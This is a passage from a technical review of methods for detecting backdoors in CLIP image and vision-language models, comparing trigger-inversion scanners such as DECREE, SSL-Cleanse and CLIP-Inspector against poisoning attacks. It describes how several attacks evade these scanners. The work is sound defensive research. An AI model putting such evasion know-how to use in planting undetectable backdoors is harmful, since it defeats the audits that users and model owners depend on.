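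That prediction is untested, as no published experiment on trigger inversion in CLIP seems to vary τ. Sun and colleagues varied the weights of their four losses, which changes how strong the push is but not how it is divided among the rivals. A useful test would change τ and the alignment weight together, keeping their ratio constant. Any remaining difference would then come mainly from how the push is divided and when it stops.

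### Dropping the temperature

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, use a loss without τ. Their scanner checks CLIP classifiers with learned prompts, such as those that BadCLIP (Bai) attacks. It has no mask. Instead, it searches for faint noise δ that covers the whole image and changes no pixel value by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a suspected target class, it minimises the margin loss

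$$L_{\text{margin}}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_{\text{target}}(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq\text{target}}s_j(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where D is a set of images. The bracket is the target's lead over its strongest rival. For each image, the gradient pushes the target up and the strongest rival down with equal strength, while all other rivals get no push. Jindal and colleagues argue that this makes the search converge faster regardless of how many classes there are, which fits the gradient, since classes that are far behind contribute nothing.

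The margin loss is almost the small-τ limit of the alignment loss, except that the limit stops at zero once the target has the highest score, while the margin loss keeps falling as the target's lead grows. It's not obvious which is better. A large lead should help the pattern work on new images. But the margin loss can also fall by widening the lead on images that the pattern already converts, even if a minority of images stay unconverted. With a small τ, the converted images contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the search concentrates on the others.

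Jindal and colleagues compared the margin loss with cross-entropy, which has the same formula as the alignment loss, and with the raw target score, which rewards similarity to the target regardless of similarity to the rivals. They used models poisoned with BadCLIP (Bai) on four datasets. The attacker's own triggers had an ASR of about 99%.

| Loss | ASR of recovered trigger, true target | Standard deviation | Average ASR for other classes |
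|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 91.09% | 8.73 | 4.62% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.45% | 13.48 | 5.26% |
| Raw target score | 77.66% | 26.96 | 5.37% |

The margin loss has the highest ASR for the true target and the lowest for other classes. But its advantage over cross-entropy is just under 10 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the cross-entropy results, and there are only four datasets. The very large spread for the raw target score may be the clearer result. When the loss doesn't include competing classes, the search sometimes finds a strong trigger and sometimes doesn't.

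The paper's formulas apply the softmax directly to cosine similarities, which amounts to τ = 1, but they leave open whether the experiments used a smaller temperature. If the experiments also used τ = 1, each of the roughly 50 candidate classes would have a probability close to 2%, and cross-entropy would do little more than raise the target's score above the average class score. The comparison with the margin loss would then be a poor test of cross-entropy, since a fair test would use a much smaller τ.

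The size of the losses reported in the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* suggests that the experiments did use a smaller τ. On the Caltech101 dataset, the average margin loss is −8.23 for the target of BadCLIP (Bai) and +5.22 for a clean model. Two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so the code must have scaled them up. The paper doesn't state the factor, but if it was CLIP's maximum of 100, the target led by 0.08 on average in the poisoned model and trailed by 0.05 in the clean one, both of which are plausible. Cross-entropy probably used the same scaled scores, in which case it already depended mostly on the strongest rivals. The main difference from the margin loss would then be that cross-entropy's gradient shrinks once the target leads.

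The number of steps also affects the results. Each search made one pass through 1,000 images, or about 32 steps, while InverTune takes a few hundred. When Jindal and colleagues halved the number of steps for the margin loss by doubling the batch size, the recovered ASR on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, fell from 83.7% to 18.7%. A loss that converges more slowly would therefore look poor after 32 steps even if it found an equally good trigger later. The comparison is good evidence for using the margin loss in a quick scan, but weaker evidence that InverTune should replace its alignment loss.

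### Choosing the text to aim at

The gradient also shows what the wording of the prompts can and can't change. Let u be the embedding of the stamped image and g_j the embedding of the text for class j, both scaled to length 1. The similarity s_j is then the dot product of u and g_j, and it rises fastest when u moves in the direction of g_j. Adding up the pushes on all the classes, the alignment loss moves u in the direction

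$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(g_{\text{target}}-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\,g_j\Big)$$

apart from any component that would only change the length of u. The direction points from a weighted average of all the texts towards the target's text.

Anything the texts share therefore cancels out. If adding "a photo of a" shifts all the class embeddings by about the same amount, the shift appears in both terms and doesn't affect the search. The same is true of the margin loss, which subtracts one text from another.

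The objective that Huang and colleagues used contains only the target's text, so a pattern can also lower the loss by making an image match photo captions in general.

A template still matters when it affects some class names differently from others. Radford and colleagues give the example of "crane", which is a bird in one ImageNet class and a construction machine in another. In a pet dataset, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the text encoder may encode it as an athlete. The embedding of an ambiguous word is a poor search target because it may not lie near the captions that the attacker used. Adding context such as "a type of pet" helps clarify the meaning.

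If both ImageNet crane classes appear in the candidate set under the same name, inversion towards either one can't fully succeed. Their texts are identical, so their similarities to any image are equal. The target's probability therefore can't exceed 50%, nor its lead over the other candidates zero. Putting both names into the same template doesn't help, because the resulting sentences are also identical.

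A defender can also average the embeddings of many templates. For ordinary classification, Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the bare class name. Averaging 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5%. The defender can compute the average embedding for each class once and reuse it, so the search takes no longer than with one template.

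Averaging seems attractive for inversion because the defender rarely knows the attacker's wording. A pattern optimised for one sentence may depend on some peculiarity of that sentence, while an average over many sentences should be closer to their shared meaning. There seem to be no published tests of this. In their preprint, Sun and colleagues say only that they combined the class names with "predefined templates", and they report no comparison between templates. We can't infer from the accuracy gains in classification how much averaging would improve a recovered trigger.

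There is better evidence that the defender's wording doesn't have to match the attacker's. For the attacks that needed text, Sun and colleagues collected 131 captions about mushrooms and assigned them to the poisoned images at random. These attacks tied the trigger to a range of sentences, while the defence used a prompt built from the class name "mushroom". The triggers recovered for these attacks still worked on most images.

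Sun and colleagues also ran their whole defence on a model poisoned with BadCLIP (Liang) while deliberately aiming at the wrong class. After the repair, the attacker's trigger had an ASR of 0.97% when they aimed at "agaric", a kind of mushroom, and 78.88% when they aimed at "bee", compared with 0.49% for the correct class, "mushroom". These figures measure the repaired model, so they are only indirect evidence about the recovered pattern, but they suggest that changing the wording has little effect if the meaning stays close and a large effect otherwise.

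When the target is a full caption, the defender may prefer to use it unchanged. Huang and colleagues did this for the birthday cake, with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", but put the shark's class name into a template. Their two searches therefore differed in the kind of target text as well as the starting point. A caption that the model saw repeatedly in training may be easier to match than a template sentence, with or without a backdoor. A better control would be another caption from the same dataset, of similar length and repeated about as often.

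### Choosing the rivals

The target's probability depends on the candidate texts it is compared with, and the size of this effect depends on τ. In the worked example, the target had a probability of 51.5% at τ = 0.07 with nine rivals. InverTune draws its candidates from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If all 999 rivals had similarities distributed like those nine, the target's probability would fall to 0.9%, even though its lead would be the same. At τ = 0.01, the target's probability with 999 rivals would still be 99.98%.

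At τ = 0.07, then, a full ImageNet list keeps the push at 99% of its maximum even after the trigger works. The long list also weakens the push against any one class. Suppose one of the 999 rivals is closely related to the target and has a similarity of 0.22, against the target's 0.233. Only this class might overtake the target, but it would receive less than 1% of the push against the rivals at τ = 0.07, compared with 99.9% at τ = 0.01.

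The alignment loss should in principle keep "tiger shark" from scoring higher than "great white shark", but with so many candidates and τ = 0.07, it barely penalizes "tiger shark". InverTune's high ASRs suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for "mushroom", probably because the backdoor raised the target's score far enough above the others. It could matter more for a target with several near-synonyms on the candidate list.

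A small τ or a margin loss makes the search concentrate on separating the target class from its closest rival, but this also has a drawback when the two are near-synonyms, such as "mushroom" and "agaric". Their embeddings differ only slightly, and the search would move images along that small difference. The attacker's captions tied the trigger to the general idea of a mushroom, so the direction that separates the two words may have little to do with the backdoor, and the search could struggle even when the backdoor is strong. A defender could merge such classes, or leave the near-synonyms out during the search and put them back when testing the result.

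Leaving classes out when measuring the ASR is riskier. A pattern succeeds if the target scores higher than every other class on the list, so removing other classes can raise the ASR but never lower it. Jindal and colleagues use up to 50 candidate classes per model, while Sun and colleagues measure ASR on ImageNet with 1,000. A recovered trigger that gets images classified as "mushroom" among 50 unrelated classes might get many of them classified as "agaric" on the full list. The two papers' ASRs for recovered triggers are therefore not directly comparable, and their models and attacks also differ.

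### When the prompts depend on the image

A defender can compute the text embeddings in advance if the prompts are handwritten, or if prompt learning has produced a single set of vectors for all images. In the classifiers that Bai and colleagues attack, the prompts depend on the image, so the defender has to recompute the embeddings at every step. With 32 images and 50 classes, that means 1,600 text embeddings per step.

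The formulas for the pushes on the similarities remain the same, but each similarity now responds to the stamped image x̃ in two ways:

$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\,s_j=\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial\tilde{x}}\right)^{\!\top}g_j+\left(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial\tilde{x}}\right)^{\!\top}u$$

The first term describes how the image embedding moves towards the text, and the second how the text embedding moves towards the image. A search with fixed texts uses only the first term. To include the second, the search has to backpropagate from the text encoder through the prompt network and the image encoder to the pixels.

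For BadCLIP (Bai), the second term appears to matter most. Jindal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of clean and triggered images and found that they largely overlapped, but the prompt vectors for triggered images formed a tight cluster. If a defender replaced the learned prompts with "a photo of a ...", the search would miss the backdoor, because the calculation would leave out the poisoned network and use only the two clean encoders.

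*CLIP-Inspector* keeps the prompt network in place and recalculates the texts for each noisy image. The 91.09% recovered ASR in the comparison of losses comes from models with such a network, so gradient descent can evidently find a working trigger even when the gradients must also pass through it.

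## Can a poisoned image encoder be detected without any labels?

Every search described so far needs a target text or a list of classes to compare. Someone who downloads only CLIP's image encoder may have neither, but can still examine where it puts images in the embedding space.

### Why classifier scanners miss poisoned encoders

Neural Cleanse recovers one trigger per label, but an encoder has no labels. The target may be a single image the attacker chose, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) notes that there are far too many possible images to try each one.

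One workaround is to train a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan that instead, but this can miss the backdoor if the classifier has no class for the attacker's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried it with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and poisoned to give triggered images embeddings similar to that of a photograph of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They scanned the classifiers with Neural Cleanse, which flags a classifier if its anomaly index, a measure of how far a trigger's size lies from the median, is above 2. The index was 2.18 for a classifier of house numbers, but only 1.23 for STL-10 (animals and vehicles) and 1.49 for GTSRB (German traffic signs), neither of which has a class for the digit one.

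*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with two other attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, using "airplane" as the target class. Both attacks add the trigger to unlabelled training images of that class. SSL-Backdoor uses a patch, and CTRL uses a faint pattern in the image's frequencies.

| Attack on the encoder | Classifier for the target's own dataset | STL-10 classifier | GTSRB classifier |
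|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder's method, target "one" | 2.18 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | 2.05 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| CTRL, target "airplane" | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

Neural Cleanse flags only two of the nine classifiers, both by a small margin. Having the target among the classes doesn't guarantee detection, since Neural Cleanse misses CTRL on CIFAR-10 itself, and STL-10 also has an airplane class. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021 preprint) reported a similar result, with the anomaly index below 2 for every poisoned classifier tested.

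Such scanners can be applied to zero-shot classification because any list of prompts turns CLIP into a classifier, though the list may lack the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far when they consider the scanners inapplicable because there is no classifier to scan.

They also considered training a second model to tell clean encoders from poisoned ones. One published method of this kind needs 2,048 clean encoders and 2,048 poisoned ones. Each poisoned encoder takes 48 hours to train, so training all 2,048 one after another would take more than 11 years.

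### DECREE: looking for the point where triggered images meet

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, makes use of the fact that a trigger has to move very different images to roughly the same place. They measured the average cosine similarity among 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, with and without the attacker's trigger:

| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
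| Poisoned encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Stamping the trigger on different images makes their embeddings almost identical in the poisoned encoder, but only slightly more similar in the clean one. A defender can therefore search for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of stamped images similar, without knowing the attacker's target.

DECREE uses a mask m and a pattern Δ, as Neural Cleanse does. For a batch of N stamped images and the image encoder f, it solves

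$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(\tilde{x}_p),f(\tilde{x}_q)\big)>0.99$$

The paper's stamping formula reverses the mask, so a value of 1 keeps the original pixel. Taken literally, that formula would make the smallest mask replace the whole image, so the version here follows the Neural Cleanse definition.

If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average similarity equals the squared length of the mean embedding. The condition therefore requires the embeddings to point in nearly the same direction, but does not specify which direction. In a poisoned encoder, the target's direction should be the easiest to reach.

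Whether an encoder is clean or poisoned, some pattern will make its embeddings of different images similar, because covering every image completely with the same picture makes the embeddings identical. A clean encoder should need a much larger pattern, so DECREE uses the pattern's size to decide whether an encoder is poisoned.

The search doesn't need the encoder's training data. Images from STL-10 worked for encoders trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same pattern size. Scanning one of these small encoders took 15 to 20 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took several minutes, plus about an hour to train the classifier it needs.

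### From pattern size to verdict

Mask sums depend on image resolution, so DECREE divides the sum by the largest sum an input image could have. The result is close to 0 for a tiny patch and 1 for a mask that covers everything. DECREE classifies the encoder as poisoned if the result is below 0.1.

Feng and colleagues justify the threshold with tests on CIFAR-10 encoders. The recovered pattern had a size of 0.037 for a patch covering 9.8% of the image and 0.049 for a patch covering 19.1%. They argue that an even larger patch would be too conspicuous for an attacker to use. They think the recovered patterns are smaller than the patches because the encoder learns only part of the trigger.

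The patch's colour matters as well as its size. With five encoders per colour, white patches gave an average of 0.037, while green and purple patches of the same size gave 0.082 and 0.081, much closer to the threshold.

The main evaluation covered 444 encoders, of which 111 were clean and 333 poisoned:

| Encoders | Target | Poisoned encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet sizes | Image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
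| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

About two thirds of the encoders process images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well DECREE works on CLIP. On CLIP alone, DECREE found 69 of 72 poisoned encoders and flagged none of 24 clean ones. If those 24 were independent, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. But Feng and colleagues started from one downloaded CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, so the clean encoders are probably more alike than 24 checkpoints from different developers.

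The poisoned encoders were also fairly easy cases. The standard trigger was a white square in the lower right corner, and Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with strong backdoors, which for image targets meant an attack success rate of at least 99%.

All three poisoned encoders that DECREE missed had captions about "one" as their target. The attacker had put the word into 18 templates, such as "a blurry photo of a ...", and Feng and colleagues suggest that having many target captions spreads out the embeddings of triggered images. This can't be the whole explanation, because DECREE found all 24 encoders that used the same templates with "truck" or "priority". Perhaps "one" is so vague that its meaning varies more from sentence to sentence.

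### What happened on BadCLIP (Liang)

Liang and colleagues ran DECREE on a clean CLIP model and five poisoned ones. One of the five was backdoored with their own attack, and another with TrojanVQA, an attack first built for models that answer questions about images.

| Encoder | Normalised size | DECREE's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 0.167 | Clean |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.136 | Clean |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 | Poisoned |
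| Carlini and Terzis | 0.054 | Poisoned |
| Blended | 0.048 | Poisoned |
| TrojanVQA | 0.017 | Poisoned |

DECREE detects four of the five but misses BadCLIP (Liang), whose recovered pattern is scattered over the whole image, as the clean encoder's is. With a threshold of 0.15, DECREE would have detected it. But with only one clean encoder for comparison, we can't tell how many clean models DECREE would flag at that threshold.

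Liang and colleagues attribute the result to how little their attack changes the model's weights, but that doesn't fully explain why the search fails. Their 16 × 16 pixel patch has a normalised size of 0.005, 27 times smaller than the solution DECREE found. If the patch made stamped images similar enough to meet DECREE's condition, it would itself be a valid solution. Either the search fails to find it, or the patch makes images match the target's text without making their embeddings almost identical.

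The second explanation is plausible because a triggered image only has to match the target text better than it matches the other texts, and it can keep many traces of its original content. The similarity between triggered images in the models of Carlini and Terzis is 0.78, well below the 0.99 that DECREE requires. Lowering this threshold might help detect such backdoors, but smaller patterns would then also meet it on clean encoders.

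### Image-wide triggers and scattered targets

DECREE looks for a small mask, but some triggers change every pixel. The mask for a Blended trigger at 20% strength has a normalised size of 0.2, twice the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder. In Feng and colleagues' tests, DECREE missed CTRL, with a mask size of about 0.23. It missed SSL-Backdoor by the same margin, but they attributed that to an attack success rate below 10%. *DeDe* (2024) also reports that DECREE fails on CTRL, and concludes that the method applies only to patch-like triggers.

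That conclusion is too broad, since the trigger DECREE recovered from the Blended encoder in Liang and colleagues' test had a size of only 0.048. DECREE must have found a compact pattern that has the same effect as the image-wide trigger, much as InverTune found a substitute for a warp.

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used DECREE's patterns to repair poisoned CLIP models built on vision transformers rather than the ResNets above. They stamped a recovered pattern on clean images and took the model's predicted ImageNet class as the backdoor's target. Then they briefly fine-tuned the model on stamped images with captions for that class, measured how the weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the original weights. This should remove the backdoor if the pattern activates it.

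On the smaller model, ViT-B/32, the ASR of the attacker's real trigger fell from 99.67% to 0.90% for Blended and from 93.12% to 0.64% for WaNet, the warping attack. Clean accuracy fell by about 6 points for Blended and 4 for WaNet. The recovered patterns must have had much in common with the image-wide triggers, but they didn't match them perfectly. Another repair method, gradient ascent, almost eliminated the Blended backdoor when it used the real trigger, but left the ASR at 76.40% when it used DECREE's patterns. Abdelraheem and colleagues give no repair result with DECREE for BadCLIP (Liang), citing Liang and colleagues' finding that DECREE can't detect it.

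These experiments also show that image-wide triggers work very well on CLIP, which attackers can poison through image–caption pairs, so an early argument for concentrating on patches is out of date. Feng and colleagues had planted a WaNet backdoor in a CIFAR-10 encoder and measured an ASR of about 10%, roughly chance for ten classes. They concluded that image-wide triggers hardly work on encoders trained without labels.

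DECREE's success therefore depends on whether some small pattern gives different images similar embeddings, even if the attacker's own trigger is large. Such a pattern exists for Blended but apparently not for CTRL, or at least DECREE didn't find one. These results don't let a defender predict which case applies to an unknown backdoor.

A single trigger with several targets causes a different problem. If an attacker plants separate backdoors, each with its own patch, DECREE only needs to find one of them. But suppose one trigger sends half of all images to one point and half to another, and the two points have a similarity of 0.9. Even if each half forms a perfect cluster, the average similarity is only 0.95, so the trigger fails DECREE's condition even though it works on every image. The search then has to enlarge the pattern until the two groups merge, which makes the result look more like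 that of a clean encoder.

Finally, the search cannot find a backdoor if the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged. Jindal and colleagues observe that encoder-based detectors rely on the attacker having trained the encoder to produce poisoned embeddings. With BadCLIP (Bai), DECREE would scan a clean encoder and return the same trigger size whether or not the classifier had a backdoor.

### SSL-Cleanse: clusters instead of labels

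Zheng and colleagues developed SSL-Cleanse for the kind of attack that DECREE failed to detect. It sorts unlabelled images into clusters by their embeddings and treats each cluster as a class. For each cluster, it then searches for a trigger that makes the embeddings of images from other clusters resemble those in this one. As in Neural Cleanse, a cluster with an unusually small trigger is the suspected target.

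SSL-Cleanse runs this search twice per cluster. One run penalises the area of the mask, which suits patch triggers. The other penalises the mask multiplied by the pattern, which allows a trigger to cover the whole image if it's faint. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if either set of results contains an outlier.

The evaluation used 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them clean and half poisoned with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL. They were trained on CIFAR-10 or on 100 ImageNet classes. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.33% of the encoders correctly. The individual results add up to a detection rate of 75% for poisoned encoders and a false-positive rate of 12% for clean ones. Accuracy was higher on CTRL (84.17%) than on SSL-Backdoor (78.5%), which suggests that the second search helps with image-wide triggers like CTRL's.

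*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack whose triggers are everyday concepts, such as a clock or a mirror, instead of fixed patterns. DECREE detected none of ten models poisoned this way, and SSL-Cleanse detected one. That detection may well have been a false alarm, because SSL-Cleanse also flags about one in ten clean encoders.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test CLIP, and their method may not transfer easily to it because the method depends on finding the right number of clusters. On the 100 ImageNet classes, a standard procedure found only 20 clusters, and accuracy was about 30 points lower than with their improved procedure, which found 100. CLIP was trained on web images of almost everything, so there is no obvious right number. The target also needs its own cluster among the defender's images, so the defender can still miss it, as with an incomplete candidate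 set. DECREE avoids this problem because its search determines the direction.

### Newer label-free methods

Some recent work on suspect encoders checks individual images and does not determine whether the model itself is poisoned. *DEFUSE* (2026), for example, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to measure how well an embedding fits the image it came from. If the original image is hard to reconstruct from the embedding, a trigger probably produced that embedding. This method makes no assumptions about the trigger's size, but it can detect a backdoor only when the defender has a triggered image.

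Other work scans models, but not image encoders on their own. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scan CLIP's text encoder without knowing the trigger or the target.

*EntropyScan* (2026) looks for backdoors in large vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, by examining how their attention is spread over an image. In a test on 96 poisoned and 96 clean models, it found about 97% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms. The test included models with ViT-L/14, an image encoder architecture that CLIP also uses. But it covered only complete models, so we don't know whether the method would work on an image encoder alone.

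## Can a delivered classifier be checked class by class?

Many organisations lack the data or computing power to adapt CLIP themselves, so they pay a provider to do it. The client supplies images and class names, and the provider returns a classifier with learned prompts. A malicious provider can follow the agreed procedure and still plant a backdoor, as in BadCLIP (Bai). That attack leaves the encoders unchanged, so a scan of them would find nothing.

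Unlike someone who has only an encoder, the client knows the possible targets of any backdoor that affects the classifier's answers, because the classifier can choose only from the client's list of classes. A scanner can therefore search for a trigger one class at a time, as Neural Cleanse does. Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector to do this. In their scenario, the client sends the model to an independent auditor, who has the weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images and a list of possible targets, but no triggered images.

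### How a faint change in the image moves the text

The provider tunes the prompts with CoCoOp, which *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced to fix a weakness of an earlier method, CoOp. CoOp uses the same learned vectors for every image. Over 11 datasets, it averaged 82.69% accuracy on the classes used in training but only 63.22% on other classes from the same datasets, well below handwritten prompts. CoCoOp makes the vectors depend on the image, which raised accuracy on the other classes to 71.69%. A client therefore has a legitimate reason to want a prompt network, which is the part the attacker poisons.

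CoCoOp feeds the image embedding f(x) into a small two-layer network h and adds the output to each of M learned vectors:

$$v_m(x)=v_m+h(f(x)),\qquad t_i(x)=\{v_1(x),\dots,v_M(x),c_i\}$$

c_i stands for the name of class i, and M is usually 4. The text encoder turns t_i(x) into the text embedding of class i for this image.

A faint trigger changes f(x) only slightly. A clean network then changes the prompts just as slightly, but the attacker trains the poisoned network to change them a lot. The same vectors go into every class's prompt, so the text encoder must combine them with the class names in a way that produces an embedding close to the image's only for the target class.

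Bai and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the clean or the triggered image to the image side and the prompt side independently. Similarity with the target's text was highest on average when both sides received the triggered image. When they instead attacked prompts that stay fixed for all images, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 95.31% on the classes used in training but only 2.21% on other classes. The version with a prompt network still worked almost every time on those other classes.

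This transfer to new data also helps the defender. Bai and colleagues tuned the prompts on ImageNet and tested the trigger on ten other datasets, and it had a 100% success rate on nine of them. An auditor can therefore expect the backdoor to work on photographs unrelated to the client's task.

### One search per class

For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector runs the following steps:

1. Start with random noise within the limit of 4 per pixel value.
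2. Add the noise to a batch of 32 images, recompute the prompts for each noisy image, and calculate the margin loss for the candidate class.
3. Adjust the noise with one step of Adam, then cut off any values beyond the limit of 4.
4. Repeat until the search has used all 1,000 images once, which takes about 32 steps, and record the average loss.
5. Add the final noise to a separate set of images and measure its ASR.

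The images come from Open Images, a public collection, and none belongs to a candidate class, so the auditor doesn't need the client's data. For models poisoned with BadCLIP (Bai), triggers recovered with these out-of-distribution images averaged an ASR of 95.3%, slightly below the 98.6% that Jindal and colleagues got with images from the classifier's own dataset.

They recommend at least 1,000 images, because the average ASR fell to 89.2% with 500 and to 60% with 100. But if each search still made one pass in batches of 32, fewer images also meant fewer steps, about 16 for 500 images and 4 for 100. With 1,000 images in batches of 64, which also gives about 16 steps, the average was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 images. So the number of steps seems to matter more than the number of images, and an auditor with only a few hundred images could probably compensate by going through them several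 times.

The limit of 4 matches the one BadCLIP (Bai) sets for its own trigger. The search cannot produce some other triggers, including WaNet's warp and Blended, which changes pixel values by 40 or more in Jindal and colleagues' tests. To detect these attacks, the scan has to find a faint substitute for the trigger.

The recovered triggers look alike whatever the attack. Their structural similarity to the clean images averages between 0.934 and 0.937 for all four attacks in the evaluation, while the attackers' own triggers range from 0.51 to almost 1. The step size of 0.1 probably explains this. The limit on how far a pixel can change is only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.06 after CLIP's preprocessing. A single early step can move a pixel most or all of the way across the permitted range, so much of the noise probably ends up at the limit.

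### From many searches to one verdict

On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* reports the attack success rate (ASR) recovered for the target class and the gap between it and the best of the other candidates. SIBA, a sparse and nearly invisible attack, changes about 3% of the pixels by at most 8.

| Model | Recovered ASR, target class | Recovered ASR, best other class |
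|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 94.7% | 28.5% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| SIBA | 92.7% | 26.9% |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 22.7% |

The target class stands out in all four poisoned models. In the clean model, the corresponding class is unremarkable, though 32 steps of faint noise still send a third of the images to some other class. A high ASR is therefore suspicious only if it is high relative to the ASR that the same search reaches for other classes.

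CLIP-Inspector makes this comparison with z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a value lies above the average. For class c it calculates

$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c),\qquad z_x(c)=\frac{x(c)-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all candidate classes. The loss has a minus sign because a low loss is the suspicious one. It adds information about how quickly the noise started to work and by how much the target won. CLIP-Inspector then standardises the values of S once more, so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and flags the model as poisoned if the highest is at least 2. The class with that score is the suspected target.

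The auditor doesn't need a clean model because the other classes serve as the reference, but the verdict therefore depends on which classes are in the candidate set and how much they vary.

### Results on 50 models

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues tuned one clean classifier and four poisoned with different attacks. Most attacks left accuracy almost unchanged. On the classes used for tuning, the clean models averaged 82.19% and those poisoned with BadCLIP (Bai) averaged 81.73%. Only the SIBA models were noticeably less accurate, at 75.91%.

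CLIP-Inspector was compared with Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor. Pixel Backdoor, a scanner presented by Tao, Shen and colleagues in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), has no mask and minimises the pixel changes directly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes what appears to be the same method under another name. The method represents the increase and the decrease of each pixel by two tanh functions, which level off, so their sum behaves almost like a count of changed pixels. The penalty for changing a pixel is therefore about the same whether the change is small or large. Faint noise over the whole image, which BadCLIP (Bai) uses, receives about the highest penalty of any trigger.

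CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models (40 poisoned and 10 clean). Its AUROC was 0.973, against 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

The F1 score measures how accurately a scanner flags target classes. It combines the share of target classes the scanner finds with the share of flagged classes that are targets, and it reaches 1 only if both shares are 100%.

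| Attack | ASR of the attacker's trigger | Targets found by CLIP-Inspector | F1, CLIP-Inspector | F1, Pixel Backdoor | F1, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 99.04% | 9 of 10 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Blended | 99.73% | 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| SIBA | 66.30% | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 92.52% | 8 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Across all 50 models, CLIP-Inspector found 37 of the 40 target classes and also flagged 3 non-target classes. Pixel Backdoor found 24 targets and flagged 55 non-target classes, while Neural Cleanse found 4 targets and flagged 140 non-target classes.

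The SIBA result is the most surprising because the attack itself often failed. On ImageNet, the attacker's trigger had an ASR of only 19.9%, yet CLIP-Inspector still identified the target. On Caltech101, the recovered noise had an ASR of 92.7%, compared with 63.5% for the attacker's trigger. SIBA is limited to changing a few pixels, while the search can change all of them, so a scan can detect a backdoor that the attacker's trigger rarely activates.

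The comparison with the older scanners is less fair than it looks, because none of the four attacks uses an ordinary visible patch. *UNICORN* (2023) explains that methods searching for a small, static pattern of pixels don't generalise to filters and warps. Bai and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse gave their poisoned Caltech101 model scores as small as a clean model's.

Even so, these backdoors do affect the masks that Neural Cleanse finds. On Caltech101, the mask for the target class sums to 9,875 in the clean model, 3,836 with BadCLIP (Bai) and 575 with Blended. But the sums for other classes vary widely, reaching more than 17,000, so Neural Cleanse flagged only one of the four targets as an outlier. A patch attack on the prompt network would show how much of CLIP-Inspector's advantage comes from the choice of triggers.

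Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor. Both made five passes through the images instead of one, which probably explains most of the difference.

Jindal and colleagues also ran CLIP-Inspector, with the same settings, on CLIP models with a poisoned image encoder and no prompt network. The triggers were a patch of random noise, a triangle and written text. The recovered noise had ASRs of 98.75%, 96.88% and 62.4%, and the anomaly scores were between 4.38 and 6.15, all far above the threshold. This isn't surprising, because the search doesn't require the backdoor to be in the prompts. But the test covered only three triggers, all conspicuous, and didn't include BadCLIP (Liang), the attack that defeats DECREE.

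### How much is 47 out of 50 worth?

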